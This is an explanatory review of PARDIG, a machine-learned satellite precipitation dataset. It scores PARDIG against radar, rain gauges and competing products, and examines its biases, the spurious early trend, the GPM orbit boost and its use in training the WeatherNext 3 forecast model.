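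PARDIG-NRT has more hits and fewer false alarms than MSWEP-GC and IMERG Final. Simply adding rain to a map would increase both hits and false alarms. ERA5 has the fewest false alarms only because it seldom produces 4 mm in an hour.

A CSI of 0.37 can look worse than it is because a misplaced shower counts both as a miss where it rained and as a false alarm where it didn't. If a map shows a rain area of the right size but only half of it overlaps the real one, there are 50 hits, 50 misses and 50 false alarms for every 100 points where it rained, which gives a CSI of 0.33.

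### Results against radar

The US data come from MRMS, the composite of about 180 radars. EURADCLIM, from the Dutch weather institute KNMI, covers Europe, and Radar-AMeDAS, from the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), covers Japan. All three combine radar with gauge readings. The main test covers 2016 to 2023, when all seven products and all three networks have data.

| CSI, hourly totals | US, 1 mm | US, 4 mm | US, 25 mm | Europe, 1 mm | Europe, 4 mm | Europe, 25 mm | Japan, 1 mm | Japan, 4 mm | Japan, 25 mm |
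|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG-NRT | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| PARDIG-LR | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| MSWEP-GC | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| IMERG Final | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| IMERG Early | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
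| HRES | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| ERA5 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Over the United States, PARDIG-NRT's score is about 12% higher than MSWEP-GC's at 1 mm, 28% higher at 4 mm and four times as high at 25 mm. PARDIG-LR scores only slightly lower than PARDIG-NRT despite its coarser inputs.

MSWEP-GC probably has an advantage in the United States and Europe, because Wang and colleagues trained its models partly on Stage-IV, a US dataset that combines radar and gauges, and on EURADCLIM, but not on Japanese radar data. At 1 mm, PARDIG-NRT's lead over MSWEP-GC is about 0.06 in the United States and Europe and 0.13 in Japan. PARDIG-NRT's lead over IMERG Final, which was not trained on data from any of these networks, differs less between the United States (0.11) and Japan (0.14).

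The leads are also steady from year to year. Over nine years in the United States, PARDIG-NRT's lead over IMERG Final at 1 mm averaged 0.109, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Shalev and colleagues ran paired t-tests on the yearly scores, and every comparison at this threshold was significant at p < 0.001, so a few lucky years can't account for the result. These tests don't establish whether the same lead exists in places without radar.

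#### The heaviest rain

At 25 mm, PARDIG-NRT's CSI of 0.12 over the United States is about ten times IMERG Final's, but still low. For every 100 observed events, PARDIG-NRT detects about 20 and produces about 63 false alarms, so about three quarters of the events it maps are false. IMERG Final detects about 2 and produces about 16 false alarms. At 50 mm, PARDIG-NRT's CSI falls to 0.03.

Part of the difficulty is scale. Shalev and colleagues compare the maps with individual radar pixels, each 1 to 2 km wide. Averaging over a 0.1° cell lowers the peaks of small storms, so even a perfect map of cell averages would miss some of those peaks at the 25 mm threshold. PARDIG's network estimates rates for patches about 5 km across, while ERA5 and MSWEP give averages over larger cells, so the comparison probably favours PARDIG somewhat in heavy rain. The paper doesn't repeat the test with radar data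 averaged over 0.1° cells, which would show the size of this advantage.

Another possibility is that the other products have the right storms slightly out of place. The team checked this with the Fractions Skill Score (FSS), which compares the share of points above a threshold within a square between two maps, regardless of where in the square those points lie. A perfect map scores 1. With squares about 100 km wide and a threshold of 25 mm, PARDIG-NRT scores 0.51 over the United States, MSWEP-GC 0.26 and IMERG Final 0.13.

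Small displacements therefore don't explain the gap, but a shortage of heavy rain explains part of it. MSWEP-GC reaches 25 mm only about a fifth as often as the radar. A map with a fifth as many heavy-rain points as the radar in every square would have an FSS of about 0.38, wherever the points fell within each square.

### Results against rain gauges

The gauge test covers far more countries than the radar test. Shalev and colleagues started with 46,298 stations from 2018 to 2023. They removed stations with too few wet or dry hours, short records, wrong coordinates or duplicate feeds, and those that report mainly when it rains, leaving 36,678. They calculated each product's CSI at every station for a threshold of 1 mm in an hour and treated differences below 0.01 as ties.

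| Stations | Number | PARDIG-NRT better than IMERG Final | PARDIG-NRT better than MSWEP-GC | Mean CSI, PARDIG-NRT | Mean CSI, IMERG Final | Mean CSI, MSWEP-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36,678 | 89.9% | 65.4% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 30°S to 30°N | 2,841 | 96.8% | 92.5% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Elsewhere | 33,837 | 89.3% | 63.2% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

IMERG Final is better at 4.6% of all stations and MSWEP-GC at 19.9%. The rest are ties.

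PARDIG-NRT's mean score is the same inside and outside the tropical belt, but the other two products score worse in the tropics, so its lead is larger there. One would expect this from a map that doesn't depend on nearby gauges, and it matters because the tropics have few alternatives.

The comparison with MSWEP-GC is biased against PARDIG. MSWEP-GC's daily correction uses many gauges that also belong to the test network, so the test measures MSWEP-GC where its corrections are strongest. The figure for all stations also mostly reflects the middle latitudes. If the two latitude belts counted equally, in line with their areas, PARDIG-NRT would be better than MSWEP-GC at about 78% of stations instead of 65.4%.

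A single station's result is less reliable. A station needs only 50 hours with at least 1 mm of precipitation to be included, and with so few events, chance alone can shift its CSI by about 0.05, several times the margin for a tie. But chance can't produce a lead at nine stations out of ten, and PARDIG-NRT leads IMERG Final by at least 0.10 at more than a third of the stations.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of stations either. In an earlier abstract, Shalev and colleagues reported that PARDIG outperformed IMERG, ERA5 and HRES at about 28,000 stations. They later added more stations and the comparison with MSWEP.

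All scores are lower against gauges than against US or Japanese radar, partly because a gauge samples a single point. At 25 mm, PARDIG-NRT's mean CSI is 0.06, MSWEP-GC's is 0.02 and IMERG Final's rounds to zero.

### Longer totals

Many users need daily rather than hourly totals. Adding up hourly values should reduce the effect of timing errors, because rain that a product places an hour late usually still counts toward the right day. NASA notes that users can accumulate IMERG's data over longer periods to increase its skill.

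Over 6-hour windows, both PARDIG versions still outperform all other products at every threshold in all three radar regions. Over 24 hours, PARDIG-NRT keeps its lead in the United States and Japan but not in Europe, where MSWEP-GC matches it at 2.4 mm a day and is slightly better between 12 and 48 mm. At 24 mm, for example, MSWEP-GC scores 0.26 and PARDIG-NRT 0.24. PARDIG is ahead again at extreme totals of 96 mm or more. PARDIG-LR also falls slightly behind MSWEP-GC in the United States at around 24 to 48 mm a day.

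A likely reason is that MSWEP-GC is corrected with daily gauge totals, which don't show in which hour the rain fell, so the correction improves daily totals more than hourly ones. Europe has many gauges, and EURADCLIM, the reference there, is adjusted to gauges and was part of MSWEP's training data.

Shalev and colleagues don't report the Kling-Gupta Efficiency, the daily score that Wang and colleagues used to rank 19 products, so PARDIG can't be placed in that ranking yet. The CSI only measures whether a map crosses a threshold, not how far off a daily total is.

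### Individual storms

The paper includes five case studies, each with eight consecutive maps. The table gives the CSI at average rates of 4 and 15 mm/h over the stated window. A dash means the paper reports no score.

| Storm | Window | 4 mm/h: PARDIG-NRT | IMERG Final | MSWEP-GC | 15 mm/h: PARDIG-NRT | IMERG Final | MSWEP-GC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas floods, July 2025 | 1 hour | 0.50 | 0.38 | – | 0.29 | 0.08 | – |
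| Slovenia floods, August 2023 | 3 hours | 0.38 | 0.32 | – | 0.08 | 0.03 | – |
| Typhoon Shanshan, Japan, August 2024 | 6 hours | 0.46 | 0.43 | – | 0.12 | 0.09 | – |
| Storm Ciarán, Europe, November 2023 | 3 hours | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| Hurricane Harvey, Texas, August 2017 | 3 hours | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

#### The Texas floods

In July 2025, a large cluster of thunderstorms caused flash floods in Kerr County, central Texas. The event is a useful test because the rain was intense and local, and fell more than a year after PARDIG's training data end.

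PARDIG-NRT's maps show separate storm cells, as the radar does, and follow the system's rapid onset and movement. Its CSI is higher than IMERG Final's at every threshold: 0.68 against 0.51 at 0.2 mm, 0.65 against 0.50 at 1 mm, and 0.37 against 0.25 at 7 mm. At 15 mm, it is more than three times IMERG Final's.

At 25 mm, PARDIG-NRT has a CSI of 0.10 and IMERG Final 0.02. If PARDIG-NRT showed as many points with 25 mm as the radar did, only about 18 in 100 of them would be in the right place at the right hour. The map is therefore a good guide to the general location of storms, but not to which valley received the most rain.

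PARDIG-NRT's delay of several hours is too long for flash flood warnings but short enough to help emergency services look for the worst-hit areas. IMERG Final takes months, so IMERG Early is the more relevant comparison for this purpose, but the paper has no IMERG Early scores for the flood.

#### The other storms

In Slovenia, a slow-moving front caused the country's most extreme floods in recent decades. PARDIG-NRT locates the rain bands well but overestimates the rainfall in the last three maps, as the front moves south. For Typhoon Shanshan, it scores slightly higher than IMERG Final, but both score zero for rain averaging 25 mm/h over six hours, or 150 mm in total.

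During Storm Ciarán, PARDIG-NRT was the best product at 1 mm/h (0.52, against 0.49 for MSWEP-GC and 0.43 for IMERG Final) but the worst at 4 mm/h, where all products did badly.

For Hurricane Harvey, which stalled over southeast Texas in 2017, PARDIG-NRT is clearly better than MSWEP-GC at 4 mm/h, but MSWEP-GC scores higher in the heaviest rain (0.19 against 0.14 at 25 mm/h). Local gauges may have helped MSWEP-GC, since daily readings clearly show rain that stays over one area for days. PARDIG-LR also does better than PARDIG-NRT from 4 mm/h upward, possibly because the main US weather satellites in 2017 still supplied few of the channels that PARDIG-NRT uses.

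As Shalev and colleagues acknowledge, five storms chosen by the developers can't show how PARDIG performs in general. The storms are most useful as examples of the errors behind the long-run averages.

### Do the training years distort the tests?

The main radar test covers 2016 to 2023, the same years as PARDIG-NRT's training data. This overlap is normally a serious flaw, because a neural network may have memorised the correct values for those years. The team chose these years because both PARDIG-LR and EURADCLIM end in 2023.

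The network could have memorised few of the answers in the radar test, because it never trained on ground data and the GPM satellite passes over only a few percent of the places and hours tested.

The scores from 2024 and 2025 provide more direct evidence because those years are outside the training period. The table compares them with the scores from 2018 to 2023 at a threshold of 1 mm. It leaves out 2016 and 2017 because the older US satellites of those years would lower the baseline.

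| Reference | PARDIG-NRT's yearly CSI, 2018–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radar | 0.475–0.506 | 0.489 | 0.480 |
| Japanese radar | 0.494–0.519 | 0.513 | 0.489 |
| GPM | 0.508–0.514 | 0.468 | 0.465 |

The radar scores hardly change after 2023. Japan's 2025 score is slightly below the earlier range, but IMERG Early, ERA5 and HRES also scored lower there in 2025 than in 2024, so 2025 was probably harder for every product.

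The GPM scores drop as soon as the training period ends and then stay almost level. This fits better with the model having partly memorised the training tracks than with a gradual loss of accuracy. The radar scores don't drop in this way, so memorisation can't explain PARDIG's lead over the other products.

Ground data may still have influenced PARDIG in one way. Shalev and colleagues used independent benchmarks to find that IMERG was a poor input. If those benchmarks included the radar or gauge data from the final tests, the test data influenced the design. One such choice probably has a small effect compared with PARDIG's lead.

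### Places without radar, and missing competitors

For most of the world, the only radar measurements available for testing PARDIG are GPM's own. Shalev and colleagues compared PARDIG-NRT with GPM passes from 2024 and 2025 that weren't used to train it. At 1 mm/h, the CSI was 0.54 in South America and Southeast Asia, 0.52 in northern and southern Africa, and 0.50 in North America. By this measure, PARDIG reproduces GPM's measurements at least as well over these poorly monitored regions as over North America. The test can't detect errors in GPM's measurements that PARDIG has learned to copy.

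The same scores allow a rough comparison with Oya, the most similar product. The paper's tests left Oya out, although a direct comparison was possible because Brempong and colleagues have made their maps public.

At 0.2 mm/h, PARDIG-NRT scored 0.55 in both African regions in 2024 and 2025, compared with Oya's 0.52 over Africa in 2022. PARDIG-NRT scored 0.50 over nearly the whole globe, while Oya's networks for the full views of four satellites scored between 0.42 and 0.49. Because the years and regions differ, these figures suggest only that PARDIG is somewhat more accurate. Brempong and colleagues tested Oya only against GPM, so its accuracy against ground radar is unknown.

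Omitting GSMaP, the Japanese counterpart to IMERG, probably matters less. In the daily gauge test by Wang and colleagues, GSMaP had a median Kling-Gupta Efficiency of 0.38, against 0.46 for IMERG Late. The American analysis GDAS might be a stronger competitor. It scored 0.65 in that test, more than ERA5's 0.61, though Wang and colleagues attribute this to an upgrade that affects only the years since 2021.

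### Is the fine detail real?

A neural network can produce realistic texture in the wrong places, so a sharp map may still be wrong. Shalev and colleagues therefore checked how precipitation varies over distance and time.

For distance, they used the semivariogram, which is half the average squared difference between the precipitation *P* at points a distance *h* apart:

$$\gamma(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\!\left[(P(x) - P(x+h))^2\right]$$

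They divided it by the overall variance of each map, so that products with heavier rain would not automatically look more varied. The *decorrelation length* is the distance at which the result reaches 0.9, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. It is shorter for maps with patchy rain than for smooth maps.

Over the United States in 2023, the decorrelation length was 150 to 170 km for radar, depending on how the team reduced the radar data to a 0.1° grid. It was 240 km for PARDIG-NRT, 250 km for PARDIG-LR, 290 to 300 km for IMERG Final and HRES, and 330 km for MSWEP-GC. PARDIG-NRT was the closest to radar, but its decorrelation length was still about 40% to 60% longer.

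The results are similar on global maps, where PARDIG-NRT has 1.6 to 3 times as much variation as the other products at a wavelength of 100 km. But more variation isn't always better. Below 50 km, IMERG and MSWEP-GC have more variation than expected from their larger-scale patterns, possibly because of speckle between neighbouring cells. PARDIG's variation declines smoothly down to the limit of the grid.

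Unlike these two measures, the CSI gives evidence of whether the detail is in the right place, because it would fall if PARDIG added realistic but misplaced storms.

To check how much PARDIG's maps change over time, the team measured the correlation between successive 15-minute maps. The correlation would be close to 1 if the maps were nearly identical.

| Time between maps | Radar | PARDIG-NRT | IMERG Final |
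|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.67 | 0.79 | – |
| 30 minutes | – | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 60 minutes | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.51 |

PARDIG-NRT changes almost as quickly as radar over an hour, but less quickly over 15 minutes. IMERG Final changes more slowly, partly because each of its maps covers a half-hour period instead of a single moment. Morphing between satellite passes probably smooths it further.

The individual 15-minute maps are also accurate enough to be useful. Against instantaneous US radar rates in 2023, their CSI at 1 mm/h was between 0.424 and 0.428 at all four times in the hour, so accuracy barely differed among them. The hourly totals for the same year scored 0.475, although against a different radar product that includes gauge adjustment. Averaging four maps probably cancels some errors in the timing and position of showers.

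## Where and when is PARDIG unreliable?

IMERG Final scores higher than PARDIG-NRT at 4.6% of the rain gauges in the global test. Shalev and colleagues find that most of these gauges are at high elevations in mid-latitude mountains, such as parts of the Rockies and the Alps. PARDIG also underestimates winter precipitation in the Alps and probably underestimates precipitation near the poles. The GPM radar measures snow poorly, which may contribute to all three problems.

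### Mountains and winter

Shalev and colleagues compared the seasonal cycle over the European Alps with EURADCLIM, the European radar dataset, after dividing each month's average precipitation rate by the overall average. IMERG Final, MSWEP-GC and ERA5 match the radar closely in every month. PARDIG exaggerates the seasonal cycle, with too little precipitation in winter relative to summer. The comparison doesn't show which season is wrong, because a winter that is 20% too dry produces the same curve as a summer that is 25% too wet.

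The most likely cause is that the radar detects snow and drizzle poorly. For particles much smaller than the radar's wavelength, the echo grows with the sixth power of their diameter. If the same amount of water falls as drops half as wide, there are eight times as many drops, but each returns 1/64 of the echo, so the total echo is an eighth as strong. Ice particles reflect about a fifth as much as water drops of the same size. When the echo is too weak to detect, the footprint counts as dry in the training data, and the network learns to associate those clouds with no precipitation.

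Mountains make this worse, because the echo from the ground hides the lowest part of the radar's profile. CORRA has to estimate precipitation there from the echo higher up, so it may miss snow from a shallow cloud against a slope if all of that snow is within the hidden layer. NASA improved the correction for this effect in version 7 of CORRA, but still reports that its snowfall rates over land are too low, partly because it misses some of the snow.

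IMERG Final's estimates of Alpine winter precipitation are about right, even though NASA calibrates its microwave rates to CORRA. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation, because NASA also scales IMERG Final to monthly gauge totals, which it first raises to allow for snow that the wind carries past the gauges. That step could correct a winter deficit. IMERG Early wouldn't be a clean test either, because NASA now adjusts it to the long-term behaviour of IMERG Final.

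The snow explanation is fairly convincing for the winter deficit but less so for the mountain gauges. If snow were the main problem there, PARDIG would score worse than IMERG Final mostly in winter, but Shalev and colleagues don't split the gauge scores by season. They also point out that weather models and satellites are generally less reliable for mountain precipitation, which could make PARDIG less accurate all year round.

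### High latitudes

Between 40°S and 40°N, PARDIG-NRT's average precipitation at each latitude is close to that of IMERG, ERA5 and HRES. But poleward of about 50°, ERA5 and HRES have the most precipitation, IMERG and MSWEP-GC have less, and the two PARDIG versions have the least.

Two problems probably contribute. The belts between 50° and 67°, about 15% of the Earth's surface, have GPM training data, but much of the precipitation there is light or frozen, and geostationary satellites view the clouds at a steep slant. Beyond 67°, another 8% of the surface, there are no training data, so the network applies what it learned at lower latitudes. Any deficit it learned at 60° would therefore carry over towards the pole. Shalev and colleagues offer these causes as hypotheses and advise caution with the polar estimates.

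PARDIG's average is the lowest, but no reference is good enough to show whether it is wrong. NASA warns that IMERG is also less accurate near the poles, especially over Antarctica, where snowfall is too light to detect reliably. In December 2023, IMERG Final's average for parts of eastern Siberia exceeded 1 mm/h, or more than 744 mm for the month, an error NASA attributes to faulty calibration.

Gauges can't resolve this either, because they miss some precipitation in wind and the correction for those losses is uncertain. Snow mass estimates from the GRACE gravity satellites suggest that a standard correction adds too much at high latitudes, and NASA has replaced it over northern Eurasia. Still, the radar's known errors with light rain and snow both lower PARDIG's estimates, so they are probably too low here, by an unknown amount.

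### Light rain and the share of the globe that is wet

The products have similar global averages but very different mixes of light and heavy rain. The table covers the same 400 random hours as those averages. The average rate in wet areas is an upper limit, because it is calculated as if all precipitation fell in places with at least 0.1 mm.

| Product | Share of area with at least 0.1 mm in an hour | Average rate in wet areas (mm/h) | Rate exceeded by 1 in 1,000 values (mm/h) | Rate exceeded by 1 in 100,000 values (mm/h) |
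|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARDIG-NRT | 7.4% | 1.5 | 11.4 | 59 |
| PARDIG-LR | 6.5% | 1.6 | 12.0 | 57 |
| MSWEP-GC | 9.6% | 1.3 | 12.4 | 46 |
| IMERG Final | 10.2% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 34 |
| IMERG Early | 11.1% | 1.1 | 9.8 | 37 |
| HRES | 16.9% | 0.7 | 6.8 | 35 |
| ERA5 | 18.2% | 0.7 | 5.9 | 23 |

Part of the difference comes from scale, so there is no single true share. If a 25 km² shower drops 10 mm in an hour, the average over an ERA5 cell at the equator (about 770 km²) is 0.3 mm, and the whole cell counts as wet. PARDIG's network estimates rates for patches of about 20 km², so most of the same area would count as dry.

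Ground radar shows that the products also have real errors. Dividing a product's recall by its precision gives the number of events on its maps relative to the number on the radar's. By this ratio, PARDIG-NRT shows at least 0.2 mm of precipitation in an hour about 3% less often than radar over the United States, 12% less often over Europe and 20% less often over Japan. ERA5 does so 57%, 54% and 25% more often than radar in the same regions. IMERG Final is within 8% of radar in all three, but it puts light rain in the wrong place or hour more often than PARDIG-NRT does. Its CSI at this threshold is 0.38 over the United States, compared with 0.53 for PARDIG-NRT.

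PARDIG shows too little light rain, perhaps because the GPM radar detects drizzle poorly. The shortage may be larger over the oceans, where low clouds can drizzle for hours and there is no ground radar to check the maps. The real share of the globe with light rain is therefore probably higher than PARDIG-NRT's 7.4% but well below ERA5's 18.2%.

PARDIG has the highest precipitation rates of all the products, but they aren't always realistic. Compared with radar, it reaches 50 mm in an hour about as often over the United States, roughly twice as often over Japan and far too rarely over Europe.

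### The early record

PARDIG-LR begins in 1999, but its early years are too dry. Shalev and colleagues sampled 400 hours from each year since 2001, between 60°S and 60°N. PARDIG-LR's average for 2001 to 2005 is 13% below its average for 2016 to 2023, and 17% below it over land. The average rises between 2006 and 2008 and then stays level, with 2008 to 2013 within 1% of the later period. ERA5 and IMERG show no such rise, so the change almost certainly comes from PARDIG-LR, not the weather. The check leaves out 1999 and 2000.

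#### The false trend

Anyone who fits a straight line through the whole period will find a large increase in precipitation. To estimate its size, set the later average to 1, use 0.87 for 2001 to 2005, and let the value rise evenly through 0.913 in 2006 and 0.957 in 2007 to 1 from 2008 onward. The slope of the best-fitting line from 2001 to 2023 is

$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t-2012)(y_t-1)}{\sum_t (t-2012)^2} = \frac{6.59}{1012} \approx 0.0065,$$

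where *t* is the year and *y*ₜ is that year's value. That is an apparent increase of 6.5% per decade, or about 60 mm a year more in each decade. Over land, the same calculation gives 8.5%. Climate scientists expect global precipitation to rise by roughly 1% to 3% per degree of warming, which at 0.2 °C per decade is well under 1%. The false trend is therefore at least ten times as large as the real one should be.

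MSWEP-GC has a similar fault at a different date. Its average is 7% to 10% too low from 2001 to 2013, both overall and over land, then steps up in 2014 and 2015, when its inputs changed. If the deficit is 8.5% until 2013 and half that in 2014, the false trend is 5.4% per decade. The step is smaller than PARDIG-LR's but nearer the middle of the period, where a step of a given size changes the fitted trend more.

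Changes in the gauge network can also create breaks in MSWEP. The Climate Data Guide's *Global high-resolution precipitation* notes that the number of daily gauges in a three-hourly version of MSWEP varies over time and by location.

#### Why the early years are dry

Shalev and colleagues suspect that PARDIG is less reliable in the early 2000s because microwave coverage was sparser and geostationary sensors were older, and possibly because they trained the network only on data from 2014 onward. Reliability doesn't jump in 2014, which suggests that the inputs matter more than the training period.

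A more specific possible cause of the rise in PARDIG-LR's average is a change in the available microwave data. One of the three types of microwave instrument that PARDIG-LR uses, the Microwave Humidity Sounder, first went into orbit in May 2005, and a second one followed in October 2006. Earlier satellites carried a similar instrument, AMSU-B, which is not listed among the three. If Google left out AMSU-B, the network had few of the high-frequency channels that respond best to ice in storms until about the time the average began to rise.

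When this information is missing, PARDIG's probability thresholds could make it miss rain. Suppose that with good data, the network gives one point a 40% chance of at least 1 mm/h and another a 10% chance. PARDIG-LR's threshold is 28%, so the map shows at least 1 mm/h only at the first point. With poorer data, the network might fail to tell the points apart and give both a 25% chance. The expected number of rainy points is the same, but neither reaches the threshold. Nobody has tested this explanation, but Google could do so by rerunning the network on a recent year without microwave data.

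#### Breaks in the newer record

PARDIG-NRT is less reliable over the United States in 2016 and 2017 than in later years. Its CSI against US radar at 1 mm was 0.455 in 2016 and 0.465 in 2017, below PARDIG-LR's 0.479 and 0.480. In 2018, the first full year with GOES-16 in the eastern position, it rose to 0.506, above PARDIG-LR's score. At 15 mm, PARDIG-NRT's CSI rose from about 0.16 in 2016 to 0.24–0.25 in 2024 and 2025, while PARDIG-LR's stayed flat until its record ended in 2023. Shalev and colleagues think better GOES images may explain PARDIG-NRT's improvement.

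A record that switches from one version to the other in 2016 could contain another break, a jump of around 10% over land near the equator. PARDIG-LR peaks there at about 0.25 mm/h, while PARDIG-NRT and several other products peak at 0.27 to 0.29 mm/h. The two versions' global averages differ by less than 2%.

### Places without ground radar

Shalev and colleagues also scored PARDIG-NRT by region against GPM measurements from 2024 and 2025, which they had not used in training.

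| Region | CSI at 1 mm/h | CSI at 15 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| 67°S to 67°N | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Seven continental regions outside Europe | 0.50–0.54 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Europe | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Tropics (20°S to 20°N) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Northern extratropics (20°N to 65°N) | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Southern extratropics (65°S to 20°S) | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| North and South Atlantic, North and South Pacific | 0.46–0.49 | 0.12–0.15 |
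| Indian Ocean | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The CSI is similar across the seven regions, whether they have dense radar networks, as in North America and East Asia, or few radars, as in South America and Africa. Because the CSI depends on how common and widespread rain is, small differences in it between climates mean little.

Europe is the exception, perhaps partly because of its weather. Against ground radar at 1 mm, PARDIG-NRT's CSI is 29% lower over Europe than over the United States, but IMERG Final's is also 32% lower and ERA5's 29% lower. These three products are made in such different ways that they are unlikely to share a regional fault by chance. The European region also extends north to 65° and includes no subtropics, whereas the North American region runs from 25° to 60°.

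#### Errors that the GPM scores hide

Suppose light snow falls at 100 points and the GPM radar detects it at 40. A network that reproduces those 40 points exactly and shows the rest as dry gets a perfect CSI of 1 against GPM, but its true CSI is 0.40. The other 60 points don't count as misses in the comparison with GPM because the radar also shows them as dry.

Agreement with IMERG provides only limited reassurance, because NASA also relies on CORRA to calibrate it, so both products may inherit the same errors.

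#### Daily and seasonal cycles

The timing of precipitation is a partly independent check. All the products that Shalev and colleagues compare agree closely on the seasons in the South American monsoon region, Central Africa and South Asia, including Central Africa's two rainy seasons and South Asia's monsoon peak from June to September.

In all three regions, PARDIG-NRT's daily precipitation peak comes about an hour after ERA5's and one to two hours before IMERG Final's. PARDIG may have inherited some of ERA5's early bias through the ECMWF weather fields it uses, but IMERG Final could also be late.

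PARDIG times the daily rainfall peak well where it can be checked against ground radar. Over the US Great Plains, it follows the night-time peak in the radar data, while ERA5 misses the evening build-up and has too much rain during the day. On the Japanese island of Kyushu, PARDIG and IMERG Final both peak at about 8 in the morning, like the radar data, while ERA5 and MSWEP-GC have an exaggerated peak at about 3 in the afternoon. Over the Alps, PARDIG peaks at the right time, in the late afternoon, but the peak is too strong and the nights are too dry.

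These results make PARDIG's tropical timing more credible but don't confirm it. The GPM satellite passes over each place at different times of day, so its own measurements, averaged over many years, could help show which dataset's peak time is right. The published comparison doesn't include those measurements.

### The change in GPM's orbit

On 7 and 8 November 2023, NASA and JAXA raised the GPM satellite's average altitude from 407 to 442 km. High solar activity had increased drag on the satellite, and the higher orbit should keep it working into the early 2030s, according to JAXA's *GPM Orbit Boost* (2023). Nearly all of PARDIG's training data predate the boost, while all the GPM measurements in the 2024 and 2025 tests were made after it. Shalev and colleagues do not mention the change.

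Kubota, Masaki and colleagues (2024) found in *Early evaluation of effects on Dual-frequency Precipitation Radar observations* that the boost reduced the radar's sensitivity by 0.7 to 0.9 decibels, so the weakest echo it can detect is now about a fifth stronger than before. The footprints directly below the satellite grew from 5.04 to 5.48 km across, increasing their area by 18%. NASA's *Notification of Upcoming GPM Orbit Boost* says the agency had to update CORRA and other algorithms for the new viewing conditions. Even so, NASA later found an apparent jump in CORRA's values at the time of the boost.

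The GPM measurements changed at almost the same time as the training period ended, which complicates the evidence that PARDIG memorised some of its training data.

An earlier boost gives a rough idea of the possible effect. NASA reports that CORRA's tropical values fell by about 6% over the ocean and 4% over land when it raised the orbit of TRMM, the radar satellite that preceded GPM, in 2001. If the 2023 boost removed 5% of GPM's events at 1 mm/h at random, and PARDIG and GPM had the same number of events before it, PARDIG's CSI would fall from 0.51 to about 0.49, roughly half of the observed drop to 0.47. Lower sensitivity also can't explain much of the drop at 15 mm/h, because rain that heavy produces a strong echo. Larger footprints could lower some peaks, though.

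Memorisation therefore still seems likely, but its effect may be smaller than it appears from the scores. A cleaner test would be to retrain the network without one year of data from before the boost, then score it on that year.

The boost should not have caused a jump in PARDIG's maps, because the finished network doesn't take GPM measurements as input. The boost doesn't affect the tests against ground radar either.

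## Do the datasets improve weather forecasts?

Most of the evidence comes from WeatherNext 3, which uses SatWeave's images as input and PARDIG's maps as a training target. The part of the model trained on PARDIG produces precipitation forecasts that agree better with US radar than those from the parts trained on IMERG or on data from ECMWF's models. The advantage is less clear when the forecasts are compared with rain gauge measurements. The evidence on how much the satellite images contribute is indirect.

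### Why forecasts inherit faults from training data

Training adjusts a neural network so that its forecasts match a record of the weather that followed, including the record's mistakes. If 20 mm of rain typically falls in a region at 5 p.m. but the record shows 10 mm at 1 p.m., training counts a correct forecast as an error, and the network learns to predict too little rain too early in the day.

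Most global AI weather models have been trained on *analyses*, a weather centre's best estimates of the state of the atmosphere. The accompanying precipitation data has the faults described earlier for ERA5, such as too much light rain and too little heavy rain. Yuval (2026), in *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation*, says that AI models trained on such data reproduce these weaknesses. Google's *Benefits and limitations* gives a similar warning about the WeatherNext models.

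Random errors in the record make a network's forecasts less confident. If IMERG often puts a storm in the wrong cell, the network can't predict the direction of the error, so it has to spread its probabilities over several cells. Training on a more accurate record should therefore make forecasts both less biased and more confident. WeatherNext 3 probably also reproduces PARDIG's own errors, such as too little winter precipitation in the Alps.

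### How WeatherNext 3 uses the two datasets

WeatherNext 3 forecasts the weather up to 15 days ahead. It produces an *ensemble* of 64 forecasts, each with different random noise, and the differences between them show how uncertain the forecast is. Each forecast advances in six-hour steps and gives hourly precipitation totals within each step.

The satellite mosaic lets a new forecast start every hour. ECMWF produces an analysis every six hours, and the latest available one is between 6 and 12 hours old by the time the next one is out. The newest mosaic frame is about an hour old. *WeatherNext 3* gives the example of a forecast made at 14:00 UTC, when the latest available HRES run is from 06:00. The model takes that run's forecast for 08:00 as its starting state and adds hourly images up to 13:00. It also predicts future satellite images and feeds them into its next step to carry the satellite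 information forward.

PARDIG improves live forecasts only through what the model learned from it in training. PARDIG and IMERG both arrive too late to help start a live forecast, so the team hid these inputs in 90% of training cases to teach the model to forecast without them. The model has separate outputs for precipitation as estimated by PARDIG, IMERG Final and ECMWF's models, and these outputs share most of the network.

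### The continuous ranked probability score

The CSI, used earlier to judge maps, needs a yes-or-no answer at each point. An ensemble gives a range of answers, so the main score for WeatherNext 3 is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For an ensemble of *M* forecasts *x*ᵢ and an observed value *y*, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|$$

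Lower scores are better. The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the observation. The second term lowers the score when the forecasts are spread out, so that an ensemble isn't penalized for representing uncertainty. For precipitation totals, the score is in millimetres, and for a single forecast it equals the absolute error.

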